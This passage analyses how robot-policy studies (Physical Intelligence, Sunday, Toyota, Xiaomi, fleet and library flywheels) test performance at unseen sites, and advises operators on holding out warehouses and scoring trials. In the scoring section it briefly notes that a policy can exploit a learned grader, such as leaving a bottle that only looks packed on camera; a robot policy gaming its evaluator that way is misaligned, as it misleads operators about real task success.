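| With the wider mixture | About as good as the control | The control |
| Without the wider mixture | Worst of the four | Significantly worse than the control |

Data from the test rooms gave a large advantage when the policy trained without the mixture, but one too small to see when it trained with the mixture. The gain from familiarity therefore depends on what else the policy has learned as well as on the building. Local data also didn't guarantee a good score. The policy trained only on the test rooms did worse there than the 104-location policy, which had no training data from them.

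The company also tested whether the robots followed instructions in two unseen kitchens. In each trial, the robot had to move the one object out of five that the instruction named. The correct object was farther away than the others, so a policy that ignored the instruction would pick it only about 20% of the time. Performance again rose with the number of training locations. It rose faster for kinds of object that appeared in training than for new kinds, such as a funnel or safety goggles. Each new home adds new objects as well as a new layout, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

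### What the comparison could have missed

Each policy had ten trials per task, or 40 in all. The company alternated between policies and used a t-test to judge whether differences were larger than chance would explain. Still, 40 trials can miss a sizeable gap. If single trials vary around a policy's average with a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two 40-trial averages has a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. If data from the test rooms really added 10 points, the test would detect the gain only about one time in three. A gain of that size, such as from 75% to 85%, would matter to a household. The trials also came from only four locations, which adds uncertainty about results in other homes.

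The control policy may also differ from the 104-location policy in more than its access to the test homes. Physical Intelligence describes it once as trained directly on data from the test homes and once as including those homes in its training set. If it was trained only on the test homes, the comparison is between a small amount of local data and much more varied data from elsewhere, as with the epilepsy models that did as well with data from four other sites as with local data. That comparison is useful to a customer choosing between a general policy and one built for its own rooms. But to measure how much familiarity with the test rooms helps, the company would need to compare the 104-location policy with one trained on similarly varied data plus data from the test rooms.

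The company also used the mock rooms to compare training mixtures, ways of breaking a job into steps, and π0.5 with its predecessors. If the engineers kept whatever scored best there, the rooms were in effect validation sites, and the absolute scores would be too high. This would affect the comparison with the control less, because both policies used the same recipe and would both have benefited.

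The company ran the drawer, laundry and dishes tasks in each of three real homes, with ten trials per task, and reported that the mock-room scores were representative of the real ones. This makes it less likely that the mock rooms were unusually easy. But the company tested no control in the real homes, so the finding that local data added little comes entirely from the mock rooms. It also chose the homes itself, and there were only three. It acknowledged that π0.5 failed persistently in some environments, for example because a drawer had an unfamiliar handle or a cabinet was physically hard for the robot to open. A household with such a drawer would see repeated failures even if the average score was high.

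### More places or more recordings

An earlier study, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), suggested that policies benefit more from additional places than from additional recordings. Researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes collected demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which people can carry almost anywhere. They recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places for each of two tasks, pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

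They then trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 places. For each number of places, they also varied how many of the demonstrations they used, from all of them down to a thirty-second. They tested each policy five times in each of eight new places, with the same object as in training, and scored every step of the task instead of only success or failure.

Performance in new places followed roughly a power law in the number of training places, so each doubling of places shrinks the shortfall from a perfect score by about the same proportion. For example, if going from 4 places to 8 cuts the shortfall from 40% to 30%, going from 8 to 16 cuts it to about 22%. Extra demonstrations in the same places helped at first, but using all of them was hardly better than using half. Adding places helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed fixed.

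Other experiments in the study help separate the effects of new places and new objects. In a single place, a policy trained on 8 bottles or computer mice scored above 0.8 out of 1 on new ones, and a policy trained on 32 scored above 0.9. New places were harder, and when training covered only a few, each additional place raised the score less than an additional object did. A warehouse policy that handles new products in a familiar building may therefore fail in a new building.

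Based on these findings, the researchers proposed recording about 50 demonstrations in each of about 32 places, with a different object in each place. Four people following this procedure gathered enough data in one afternoon for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new places with new objects. The tasks were short, each policy did only one of them, and the researchers chose both the training places and the test places. Physical Intelligence later found that variety in the training data had a similar benefit for household jobs lasting several minutes.

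For the operator with 1,000 episodes from each of twelve warehouses, another 1,000 from each would probably do little for the thirteenth customer.

### Video of people as local data

A supplier can also learn about a place without sending a robot there. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), Physical Intelligence fine-tuned π0.5 on video from cameras worn by people. It treated a person as one more kind of robot, with hand positions as the actions, and mixed the video with the most relevant robot recordings. It then tested the policy on four scenarios that appeared only in the human video.

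In one scenario, the robot recordings included placing eggs in cartons, while the video showed people sorting eggs by colour into different cartons. In another, the robot recordings came from many bedrooms, while the video showed how to tidy one particular dresser, with the jewellery in its box and the hair ties in an organizer. Adding the video roughly doubled the average score across the four scenarios.

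The gain reflects more than familiarity with the site. Much of it may come from learning the task, since a policy that has never learned that eggs are sorted by colour can't sort them correctly in any room. The dresser task is closer to a test of familiarity with the place, but the video also showed where each item belonged. Recording the same arrangement in a different bedroom and then testing at the original dresser would separate the two effects.

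Video helped more when the policy had trained on more varied robot data beforehand. In the egg task, the policy without video stopped improving once pretraining included about 60% of the robot dataset, but the policy with video kept improving. This fits the earlier result for π0.5, where broad training made robot recordings from the test rooms less necessary. Here, broad training also made the policy better at using information from sources other than its own robot.

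Training on human video can break a site-level holdout. If the operator keeps the twelfth warehouse's robot episodes out of training but includes video from a packer's cap camera there, that warehouse is no longer held out. The operator's records need to show where people filmed as well as where robots worked.

### A new workbench in the same fleet

Toyota Research Institute ran some of the most carefully controlled tests of changed conditions, but the places were not very new. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), its researchers pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including 468 hours from nine of the institute's own robot stations, each a table with two arms. They then fine-tuned copies of it on single tasks and compared each with a policy trained from scratch on the same task's data.

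Evaluators ran 50 real trials of each policy per task and condition, blind, in random order and from matched starting positions. To test a change of place, the researchers moved a task to a station that had supplied no fine-tuning data for it. That station was still one of the fleet's nine, so the pretrained policy had probably learned from data collected there for other tasks. Testing at another station in the fleet is much less demanding than testing in another building.

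The researchers also tried new versions of the objects amid clutter and, in simulation, new lighting, textures and camera positions. These changes lowered success on most tasks. On average, the fine-tuned policies beat those trained from scratch under both the original and the changed conditions. In simulation, their advantage was statistically clear on 3 of 16 tasks under the original conditions and 10 of 16 under the changed ones. Testing only at familiar stations would therefore have understated the value of broad pretraining.

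These tests can't show how much a robot's success rate would typically drop in a new building. The researchers first tried many kinds of change informally on earlier models, then kept those that were easy to set up and avoided those that made many trials fail. This makes sense for comparing policies, since nobody can rank two policies that both fail every time. But it leaves out the most damaging changes, so the measured drops are probably smaller than some customers would see.

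### New homes without a control

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7, a successor to π0.5, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from training (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying items or wiping up a spill, and the score was the share of instructions that the robot followed. π0.7 did significantly better than both π0.5 and its immediate predecessor, π0.6. This time no version was trained with data from the test rooms, so the result shows progress between models but not how much training in the test rooms helps.

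The company also faced a new source of leakage, because it trains π0.7 partly on recordings of earlier models' tests, including failures. If it trained on every test, every test room would become a seen site for the next model. Ai and colleagues therefore kept recordings of any test designed to measure generalization out of the training data.

π0.7's training data still included recordings from other tests, such as those for folding laundry and making espresso. A version trained without any of these recordings did significantly worse on all four tasks compared. Some of the benefit must be real skill, because many of the recordings came from policies that the company had specialized for those tasks, but some may be familiarity with the company's test set-ups. Running both versions in a new room would help to separate the two effects.

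Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data and range from 60% to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. This gap concerns new tasks, so it doesn't measure the effect of a new home. They also found it hard to say which tasks were unseen, since related skills may appear elsewhere in the large dataset under another label. Holding out a home is easier than holding out a task if the company records the address for every episode.

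In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi's engineers tested familiar tasks in unfamiliar rooms. They trained their policy first on recordings from hand-held grippers in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoor spaces, and then on about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data. The four test tasks, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, appeared in the training data, but the rooms and individual objects did not. The engineers made no adjustments for each room.

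The engineers trained the policy on different amounts of a 20,000-hour set of gripper recordings to measure what the recordings contributed. The policy succeeded 26% of the time with none of the set, 53% with an eighth, 69% with half, and 75% with all of it. A model about twice the size reached 79%. On shoe storage, the policy failed every time without the recordings and succeeded in 75% of trials with the full set. These results agree with Physical Intelligence's finding that broad earlier training matters a great deal in a new home.

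However, the engineers did not report results for the same tasks in rooms that had supplied training data. The 25% of trials that failed may have done so because the rooms were new or because the tasks are hard anywhere. Xiaomi did compare familiar and changed conditions in VLABench, a simulated benchmark, where the policy succeeded 75.6% of the time under the training conditions, 62.6% with new surface textures and 53.0% with unfamiliar categories of object. With new textures, π0.5 fell further, from 65.4% to 44.9%. The texture test resembles a change of wallpaper and worktop, but the simulator leaves out much else that differs between homes.

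### When the in-house score stops telling policies apart

The highest success rate in unseen homes is 99.1%, from the robot company Sunday. Its *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports 778 successes in 785 attempts to fold laundry. The robot had to take a garment from a pile or basket, fold it and add it to a stack without help, though it could retry after its own mistakes. Sunday used one fixed policy and collected no data in a home before testing there. The garments ranged from T-shirts to leggings and from size XXS to 8XL, but excluded socks, bras and underwear. Sunday fixed the grading rules in advance, had a second annotator check each grade, and published video of every attempt.

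Sunday also measured how the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions changed with pretraining. It trained policies on different amounts of its general data, which came from people using its recording hardware, and then gave each the same additional training on a small set of in-house data. It tested them in the environments represented in that additional data and under held-out conditions, with 50 trials of each kind:

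| Pretraining data used | Failures in 50 familiar trials | Failures in 50 held-out trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 43 |
| 12% | 0 | 5 |
| A quarter | 0 | 4 |
| Half | 0 | 2 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Without pretraining, the policy succeeded in 96% of trials in familiar environments and 14% in held-out ones. An engineer who tested only in the familiar environments would have seen 48 successes, against 50 for the fully pretrained policy. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the engineer might have shipped the worse policy.

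Sunday concludes that once the gap has closed, the in-house score reliably predicts performance in real homes, so its engineers can improve the policy in-house and expect the gains to carry over. The table supports part of this, since the two scores agree with full pretraining. But from 12% of the data upwards, the in-house score stayed at 100% while the failure rate under held-out conditions fell from 10% to zero, so only the held-out tests revealed that improvement. A gap of a few points could also remain, because 50 successes in 50 trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as 94%. The engineers would need to measure the gap again as they tune the policy, since repeated in-house tuning could reopen it.

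The held-out conditions included new objects and arrangements as well as new environments, so the change of place alone doesn't explain the 82-point gap. The choice of pretraining data also affected success. In another comparison, policies trained on an eighth of the data succeeded 75.6% of the time when Sunday selected high-quality recordings and 43.8% when it sampled uniformly.

For the 99.1% result, Sunday states that it used no data from the evaluation homes or their garments in task-specific post-training or model selection. This is a stronger commitment than many developers give because it covers model selection. Sunday doesn't mention pretraining in this statement, but it describes the homes as unseen, which may mean it excluded them from pretraining too.

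Sunday doesn't give the number of homes either. Its margin of 0.3 points treats all 785 folds as independent, but folds from five homes would be much weaker evidence of how the robot would do in a new customer's home than folds from a hundred. The company breaks down its results by garment, starting position, side of the bed and colour of the sheets, but not by home. A breakdown by home would show whether the seven failures were scattered or came mostly from one bedroom.

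## What do studies of deployed robot fleets hold out?

Most published studies of robots that learn from their own work hold out something smaller than a site, such as two robots or a few dozen photographs. These studies describe the kind of data flywheel that the operator with twelve warehouses runs. Five of them, from 2025 and 2026, report large gains, which are probably real in the places where the teams measured them. Only one team describes running its improved policy in a new building, and it gives no success rate for that run.

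### Two new robots at one site

The largest of these fleets had 96 robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), researchers from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI taught two-armed robots five tabletop jobs, including folding a T-shirt, assembling a stool and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. People first demonstrated each job and corrected the robots' mistakes. The robots then learned only from their own attempts, while staff marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the table. When a robot failed, a program took about three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt and searched the fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar stretches. The policy then trained more often on those stretches.

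The researchers tested each policy on two robots of the same model that had supplied no training data, with 60 trials on each. Success ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% across the five jobs. On phone packing it was 98.3%, up from 79.2% before the robots began learning from their own attempts.

This split tests on other robots. All the training robots worked at a single collection site with room for 100. The researchers describe the test as transfer between robots of the same model and name no second site, so the two test robots very probably stood in the same building. The test also used the same three T-shirt colours, pink, green and blue, that each training robot had cycled through.

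Testing on held-out robots still exposed a problem that testing on the training robots would have missed. On the three harder jobs, human corrections collected on only one robot could make the policy worse on the test robots. The researchers suspect that it overfitted to that robot's surroundings and its one operator's habits. In the flower-arranging job, corrections from one robot gave 47 and 56 successes out of 60 on the two test robots, while corrections from eight robots gave 60 and 58. If two tables at one site can differ enough to affect results, two warehouses probably differ more.

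The same effect complicates the study's comparisons. One rival method was trained on a single robot and averaged 12.3 points lower on the test robots, but some of that gap may come from the number of training robots rather than the method. The effect of fleet size is also hard to separate from the amount of data. Success on phone packing rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96, but each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleet also supplied far more of it.

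The researchers also used the two test robots to compare settings. One setting was how long the program keeps favouring the stretches it has already found. Three values gave 70.8%, 86.7% and 82.5%. If they chose the final settings from such comparisons, the two robots served as validation robots. The best two results differ by five trials out of 120, and that gap could easily be luck.

Two robots are also a small sample. By the calculation used earlier for sites that all pass, two passes out of two show with 95% confidence only that the policy would pass on at least 22% of such robots. The true share is probably much higher, since robots of one model resemble each other more than buildings do. Each final training run also lasted only seven or eight hours, and the researchers leave longer deployments and other kinds of robot to future work.

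### New photographs of the same library

*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot called Scanford that spent two weeks photographing shelves in the East Asia Library. A vision-language model read the titles and call numbers in each photograph, and a program kept only the photographs where the readings matched the library's catalogue and the books stood in the expected order. The team fine-tuned the model on the 5,019 photographs that remained out of 8,232.

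To test the result, Grannen and colleagues labelled 71 photographs of ten shelves by hand. The original model got 23 of them right (32.4%) and the fine-tuned model got 51 (71.8%). With so few photographs, the fine-tuned model's accuracy could be off by about ten points, but the 39-point gain is too large to be due to chance.

Grannen and colleagues call the test photographs held out but don't describe how they kept the ten test shelves apart from the training shelves. The robot moved about half a photograph's width between stops, so neighbouring photographs show many of the same books. If the team set aside single photographs rather than whole shelves, the model could have trained on many of the test books, seen from almost the same angle. The same problem arises when frames from one recording are split between training and test sets.

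The team also tested the model on the hardest images in two public text collections unrelated to the library. Accuracy rose from 24.8% to 46.6% on English text and from 30.8% to 38.0% on Chinese. The model can't have made these gains by memorizing shelves, so it must have become better at reading difficult text in general. But the smaller gains don't show that the rest of the 39 points came from familiarity, because reading one blurred or vertical piece of text is a different task from listing every book on a shelf. A test in a second library would have been more informative.

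Most of the improvement, both in the library and outside it, came from the first hour and a half of data, about 1,350 photographs. After that, more photographs of the same library added little. The study of hand-held grippers also found diminishing returns when people recorded more demonstrations in places they had already covered.

Scanford's model also differs from a robot policy because it never chose a movement. Engineers programmed the arm to stop at preset heights, and the robot used laser scans of the shelves to stay in the middle of the aisle. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how a learned policy would move in another library. The record of breakdowns is more informative. People had to recentre the robot 26 times in 40 hours, including 12 times on a single day when it was scanning shelves three levels high instead of the usual seven. Grannen and colleagues suspect that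 the low shelves made the laser data noisier. These shelves were in the same building as the others, and another library might have only low shelves.

### Corrections in four familiar rooms

*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects corrections without a robot. A user carries a gripper with a phone mounted on it, and the phone's screen shows the path the current policy would take through the real scene. When the path looks wrong, the user demonstrates a better one. A server retrains the policy on the new demonstration, and the updated path appears on the phone within minutes.

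In one study, four users in four rooms corrected a robot that sorted red, green and blue blocks into matching boxes in a fixed order. The top score was 1, with partial credit. The team trained a first policy on 25 demonstrations from each room, and each user then added 12 corrections in their own room. The score rose from 0.42 to 0.82 in the second room and from 0.52 to 0.81 in the fourth.

Fang and colleagues then varied where the corrections came from:

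| Training data | Score in the fourth room | Score in the other rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 25 demonstrations from each room | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Plus 12 corrections from the fourth room | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Plus 48 corrections from the fourth room | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Plus 12 corrections from each of the four rooms | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The last two rows allow the same calculation as the two-site example, because both policies trained on 48 corrections. In the fourth room, the policy with more corrections from that room scored 0.05 higher. In the other rooms, the policy with corrections from those rooms scored 0.06 higher. Both differences are small compared with the improvement that corrections brought in every room. Training on 48 corrections from the fourth room alone raised the score in the other rooms from 0.66 to 0.87, so most of what the policy learned from them was probably how to sort blocks.

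Both policies had already trained on 25 demonstrations from every room, so the 0.05 difference measures the value of extra local data, not the full value of familiarity with a room. The first local recordings may help much more than later ones. In the fourth room, 12 corrections raised the score by 0.29, and the next 36 by only 0.05. Fang and colleagues say the comparison measures adaptation across the four rooms, not transfer to unseen ones.

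To test transfer, they would need to leave out the fourth room's demonstrations as well as its corrections, then run the robot there. Their equipment suits this unusually well because the robot arm stands on a movable table with its own battery. In a separate experiment, they used 1,600 demonstrations from 32 environments to train policies to put a computer mouse on its pad, then tested them in three new scenes with different mice and pads. Scores rose as the training data covered more places and objects. But those policies learned from ordinary demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how well the correction loop works in a new room.

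### Tests that become training data

A flywheel can also turn its own tests into training data. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang and colleagues trained one policy for 16 robots and eight jobs. Four jobs involved restocking or tidying grocery displays, and the other four, such as brewing tea and mixing a cocktail, took three to five minutes each. The policy first learned from 652.5 hours of existing recordings, then kept updating while the fleet worked for four hours and added about 60 hours of robot experience. Its average score reached 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on human demonstrations.

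About a fifth of the existing recordings, 128 hours, came from evaluations of earlier policies, so the policy was trained partly on recordings of past tests. Physical Intelligence avoided this with π0.7 by keeping recordings of its generalization tests out of training. Wang and colleagues varied the objects, clutter, shelf layouts, instructions and store configurations in their tests, but they don't say which of these were missing from the training data or name any store they held out.

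The study gives better evidence about which method learns best, since every method faced the same jobs. The two rival methods both averaged 0.85, but they trained without the recordings of earlier evaluations and without 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail, so some of the winner's lead may come from the extra data. Wang and colleagues would reply that their method is meant to learn from failures, which is reasonable if the aim is to get the most out of a fleet's records.

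The headline figure of 95% is also hard to interpret because it combines two different measures. The grocery jobs had an ordinary success rate, which averaged 99%. The long jobs averaged 0.91 on a score that gives equal credit for each step completed, with half credit for a step that needed a second try or had a minor flaw. On a job with six steps, a robot could score 0.91 by failing one step in about half of its runs, so it might finish the whole job, which is what a customer cares about, only about half the time.

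Physical Intelligence ran a similar loop for π∗0.6, a version of its household model (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). The robot practises a job while people label the outcomes and sometimes take over. A second model learns to estimate how close the robot is to finishing, and the policy uses those estimates to tell useful actions from unhelpful ones. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every job except folding varied laundry. On that job and on making espresso, successes per hour more than doubled.

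For folding T-shirts and shorts, all the new training data came from the robots' own evaluation runs. Four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds. Success passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly made the robots faster. The rising scores measure how much the policy improves at a job it is practising. The main account of the scored tests does not mention any site that the company kept out of training. The base model had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, so the skill may well carry over to new rooms, as π0.5's did.

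In another experiment in the study, the robot practiced folding one orange T-shirt that always started flat on the table, in a position where the earlier policy often left the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. This shows that practice can remove a known fault without new demonstrations, but the experiment doesn't measure how often the robot will make mistakes that nobody has seen yet.

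### Long runs at real workplaces

Companies often support their claims with long runs in ordinary workplaces. Physical Intelligence's post announcing the model, *π∗0.6* (2025), shows a robot making espresso from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night. Amin and colleagues describe a 13-hour run. Another robot assembled and labelled 59 chocolate boxes in a working factory. A third folded 50 items of laundry it had not handled before, in a home also new to it.

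The home is the only place in the five studies where a team ran a policy improved by its own practice at a site it describes as new. The run lasted more than two hours without interruption, but a robot can keep working while folding some items badly, and the company doesn't report how many of the 50 items the robot folded correctly. The post links to the full video, so a viewer could count them. Sunday's laundry test is much easier to interpret because it came with a count of successes.

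Physical Intelligence doesn't say in its post whether the robot had practised at the chocolate packer's factory before the run. If it had, the run is still good evidence of how the robot will perform there, just as the tests in the Siemens packing cell were for Siemens. As evidence about other factories, the 59 boxes are worth little more than a single trial, because they were all packed on one line.

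Long runs reveal problems that short tests miss. For example, the small-region policy described earlier did much worse once the robot ran continuously. Operators should therefore want long runs as well as short, scored tests.

### What each result supports

Most of these teams aimed to show that a learning method works, and one site is enough for that. Wang and colleagues introduce their work by describing robots spreading to more homes, stores and workplaces, but they don't report a score at a named new store.

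None of the five studies includes the matched comparison that a reader would need to calculate a familiarity gain at a new site.

| Study | Where the training data came from | What the test held out | Headline result | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Up to 96 robots at one site | Two robots of the same model | 93.3–99.2% success on five jobs | The policy works on other robots of that model in similar surroundings |
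| Grannen and colleagues, library test | 5,019 photographs of one library | 71 photographs of ten shelves in that library | 32.4% → 71.8% correct | The model reads that library's shelves much better than before |
| Grannen and colleagues, outside test | The same photographs | Two public collections of text images | 24.8% → 46.6% (English), 30.8% → 38.0% (Chinese) | Some of the skill carries over to difficult text elsewhere |
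| Fang and colleagues, corrections | Four rooms | No room | 0.52 → 0.81 in one room after 12 corrections | A few corrections help in rooms that have already supplied demonstrations |
| Wang and colleagues | 652.5 hours of earlier recordings, some from past tests, plus about 60 hours from 16 robots | No site named | Average score of 0.95 on eight jobs | The full system beat its rivals on these jobs under the tested conditions |
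| Amin and colleagues, scored tests | Broad pretraining, then demonstrations and practice on each job | No site named | Over 90% success on all jobs except varied laundry | Practice makes a policy faster and more reliable at a known job |
| Physical Intelligence, laundry run | As for the scored tests | One home and its laundry | 50 items in over two hours, with no success rate | The policy can keep working for hours in at least one new home |

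## How should an operator keep sites back for testing?

An operator can fairly measure how its robots will perform in new buildings if it decides, before recording anything, which buildings to keep out of the training data. An operator that has already trained on all its buildings must either retrain from a base model that never had the test buildings' data, or wait and test at its next customer's building.

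### State the claim and draw the buildings

The engineers start by writing down the claim that the test should support, such as "In its first week at a warehouse that has supplied no data, the policy completes at least 80% of picks at the first attempt and without help." This defines what counts as success, over what period and in what kind of place. A claim like "Our robots generalize" is too vague for any result to contradict.

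The engineers then ask the sales team which buildings are likely to come next. The team might expect grocery warehouses to account for half of next year's picks at new sites, electronics for 30% and cold stores for 20%. The engineers sort the twelve buildings by type and draw one test building at random from each type, because if they chose by hand, they would probably pick nearby sites with helpful managers. They keep near-identical warehouses from one chain on the same side of the split.

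Suppose the draw picks warehouses 3 (groceries), 8 (electronics) and 11 (a cold store) for testing. The engineers keep warehouse 6 for choosing between versions of the policy and train on the other eight. Drawing later is risky because by then the engineers know which buildings are easy for the robots, and recordings from the test buildings are already in shared storage, where somebody will eventually train on them.

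### Keep their data out

At warehouses 3, 8 and 11, the ban covers robot episodes, video from packers' cap cameras, scans used to build simulated copies, and recordings of the tests themselves. The ban works best when software enforces it. Every recording gets a site code when it is made, and the program that assembles the training set rejects any recording with a banned site's code.

The base model needs a similar check. *RoGSW4RLD* (2026), which presents a method for turning a robot model's predicted video into moving 3D scenes, kept all 1,026 episodes from two laboratories in the DROID dataset out of training and validation. The team also kept only test episodes that were on a list of DROID test episodes published by an earlier project, PointWorld. This removed 306 of the 804 episodes the team had prepared. A warehouse operator could do the same if its supplier published such a list. In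 their survey *Physical AI*, Gao and colleagues ask developers to describe their pretraining data by category, but an operator can't tell from "recordings from several logistics partners" whether warehouse 8 was included. The operator has to send the supplier the three addresses and ask. If the supplier can't answer, the operator should report the overlap as unknown.

The engineers choose checkpoints and settings only at warehouse 6, so they will want a warning if the policy starts to fit that building, before they use up the final test. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) describes a way to get one. The team uses gate trials to decide whether to keep a new policy. It also runs a separate audit of 200 episodes that it never uses for decisions, so the audit can reveal gains that appear only in the gate trials. The final results come from 500 episodes with the benchmark's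 standard starting states and 1,000 with newly drawn ones, and the team never uses them to select a policy. All these sets use one suite of tasks, whereas the warehouse operator would need different buildings for each. The operator can't spare another of its twelve buildings for an audit, but it can use each new customer's site, as described below.

### Fix the trials before running them

Before testing, the engineers set the number of trials, the starting arrangements, the time limit and the help staff may give. They might plan 100 trials in each test building, spread over four days and ten stations. If they stop when the score looks good, the result will be too high. A policy with a true success rate of 80% has about a one-in-five chance of succeeding in at least 18 of its first 20 trials, and a team that stops there will report 90% or more.

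Early stopping is safe if the statistical method allows for it. Gao and colleagues describe a sequential test that compares two policies over 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer trials at the same accuracy. That test would suit choosing between versions at warehouse 6. For the final score, a fixed number of trials is simpler and easier for a customer to check.

The rules also need to cover scoring. *Physical AI*, the Shanghai survey, recommends that a robot with a confirmed critical safety violation should fail the safety assessment even if it completes the task. If safety evidence is missing, the result should be "review required". Gao and colleagues add that a learned model that scored attempts during training should not score the final test, because the policy may have learned to exploit the model's mistakes. For example, a robot could learn to leave a bottle where it looks packed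 on camera.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* tests a way to choose the most informative trials. The evaluator lists the factors that vary, here the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, three table heights and three camera viewpoints. After some random trials, a statistical model predicts the policy's score for every untested combination and estimates the uncertainty. It then proposes the trial that should reduce the uncertainty most, and updates after each result. The researchers ran 2,331 real trials on three tasks to check the predictions. With a budget of 100 trials, the method typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random testing.

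In warehouse 11, the factors might be the item's position, the bin height and the amount of frost. The method favours trials whose predicted outcomes are uncertain, so the share of successes among the trials it ran isn't the policy's success rate. To estimate that rate, the engineers weight the model's prediction for each combination of factors by how often that combination occurs in real work. The method also explores only the listed factors, so if nobody listed the reflective floor by the loading door, the model can't predict what happens there.

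Suppose the final counts are 90 successes out of 100 in warehouse 3, 80 in warehouse 8 and 60 in warehouse 11. The plain average is 77%. Weighting by the expected mix of picks gives 81%, which seems to support the claim, but the cold store's 60% falls well short of it. With only three buildings, the plain average also has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 38 points. The operator should therefore publish all three counts so that each customer can check the building most like its own.

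### Test each new customer at first contact

An operator can test its policy at each new customer's building before training on data from that building, just as a self-driving company can when it enters a new city. The operator has to install robots there anyway, and it can still train on the data after the test.

When the thirteenth customer signs, the engineers install the robots, calibrate the cameras and freeze the policy and its settings. Over the next few days they run 100 trials under the usual rules and log all the robots' ordinary work as well. The recordings stay in a separate store until the trials are over. The engineers then collect 200 local episodes, fine-tune a copy of the policy on them, and run new trials in the fifth week. They run the untouched policy again in the same sessions, alternating it with the adapted one. If they can afford a third policy, they give it 200 extra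 episodes from other warehouses. The results might be:

| Policy | First days | Fifth week |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 74% | 79% |
| With 200 extra episodes from other warehouses | not tested | 81% |
| With 200 local episodes | not tested | 90% |

The new-site score is 74%. Over the month the untouched policy improved by 5 points to 79%, perhaps because staff learned to set the totes straight. The local data therefore added 11 points (90 − 79), not the 16 an engineer would get by comparing 90% with 74%. More data of any kind would have added 2 of those 11 points, so the familiarity gain is 9 points (90 − 81). Each difference has a margin of error of about ten points, so the operator needs to average the results over several customers before relying on them.

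Both surveys recommend reporting frozen and adapted policies separately. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this across a network of test sites. In its Open Track, evaluators compare two policies under the same local conditions without task-specific training, and the first study included 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. In the Fine-tune Track, every policy trains on the same 100 demonstrations per task, recorded with the same robot and in the same surroundings as the test. Open Track rankings predicted rankings after fine-tuning poorly. The tracks used different tasks, which may explain some of the reversals and also means the gap between the tracks doesn't measure the value of local data. Still, an operator that chooses a base model by its first-day scores may miss the one that works best after a month of adaptation.

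First-contact scores also have biases. Customers who sign early may have tidier buildings, and the sales team may turn away buildings that look difficult. The average score then applies to willing customers with suitable buildings, which is acceptable if the operator will keep selecting customers in the same way. The average should include customers who tried the robots and cancelled, because some of the worst results probably came from their buildings.

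Staff also behave differently during a launch. Engineers stand beside the robots, straighten bins and clear jams, and the customer may start with its easiest products. The log should therefore separate picks that the robot completed at the first attempt, after a retry and with human help, as Gao and colleagues recommend. If the thirteenth site's counts are 74, 9 and 11, with 6 failures, the operator could report 74%, 83% or 94%, depending on what it counts as success. The claim in this example covers only first-attempt picks, so the operator should report 74%.

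Other launch problems, such as a loose camera mount or a slow network connection, can make the first day's score too low, so the engineers should finish calibration before the trials begin. But if they also adjust the robot's speed or the image cropping until the picks go well, they have fitted the system to the building before testing it. They should adjust only the settings that the installation manual lists for adjustment at every site.

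The policy also changes between launches. If warehouse 13 receives version 5 and warehouse 16 receives version 8, a higher first-contact score at warehouse 16 could mean that the policy has improved or that the site is easier. Running version 5 for a few dozen trials at warehouse 16 would help separate these explanations.

### Four checks for hidden overlap

A site code can be wrong, and two buildings with different codes can be nearly identical. The engineers can run four checks before trusting a score.

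An operator should record the robot's position with every episode, on a map that covers all the sites, then measure how far each test scene is from the nearest training scene and list the shortest distances. Between separate warehouses, these should be hundreds of metres or more. A distance of two metres probably means someone moved a robot and forgot to change its site code. In the driving study by Poh and colleagues, the advantage of familiar streets disappeared beyond about five metres, which is a rough guide for tests within one building. That threshold may not suit a robot arm, whose whole task fits on one bench. Distance also doesn't show whether a sister building 300 kilometres away has the same shelves and lamps.

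For image matching, the operator takes the first frame of each test episode, before the arm moves, and masks out the robot. A pretrained image network is then used to find the training frame with the most similar embedding. The operator runs the same comparison between pairs of training warehouses known to be different, to learn how much similarity is normal. A person then checks the 50 most similar pairs of test and training frames. This can find sister buildings and mislabelled recordings, but it can miss the same bench seen from another angle, and identical grey bins can cause false alarms. It can't find overlap with the base model's training images, because the operator doesn't have them.

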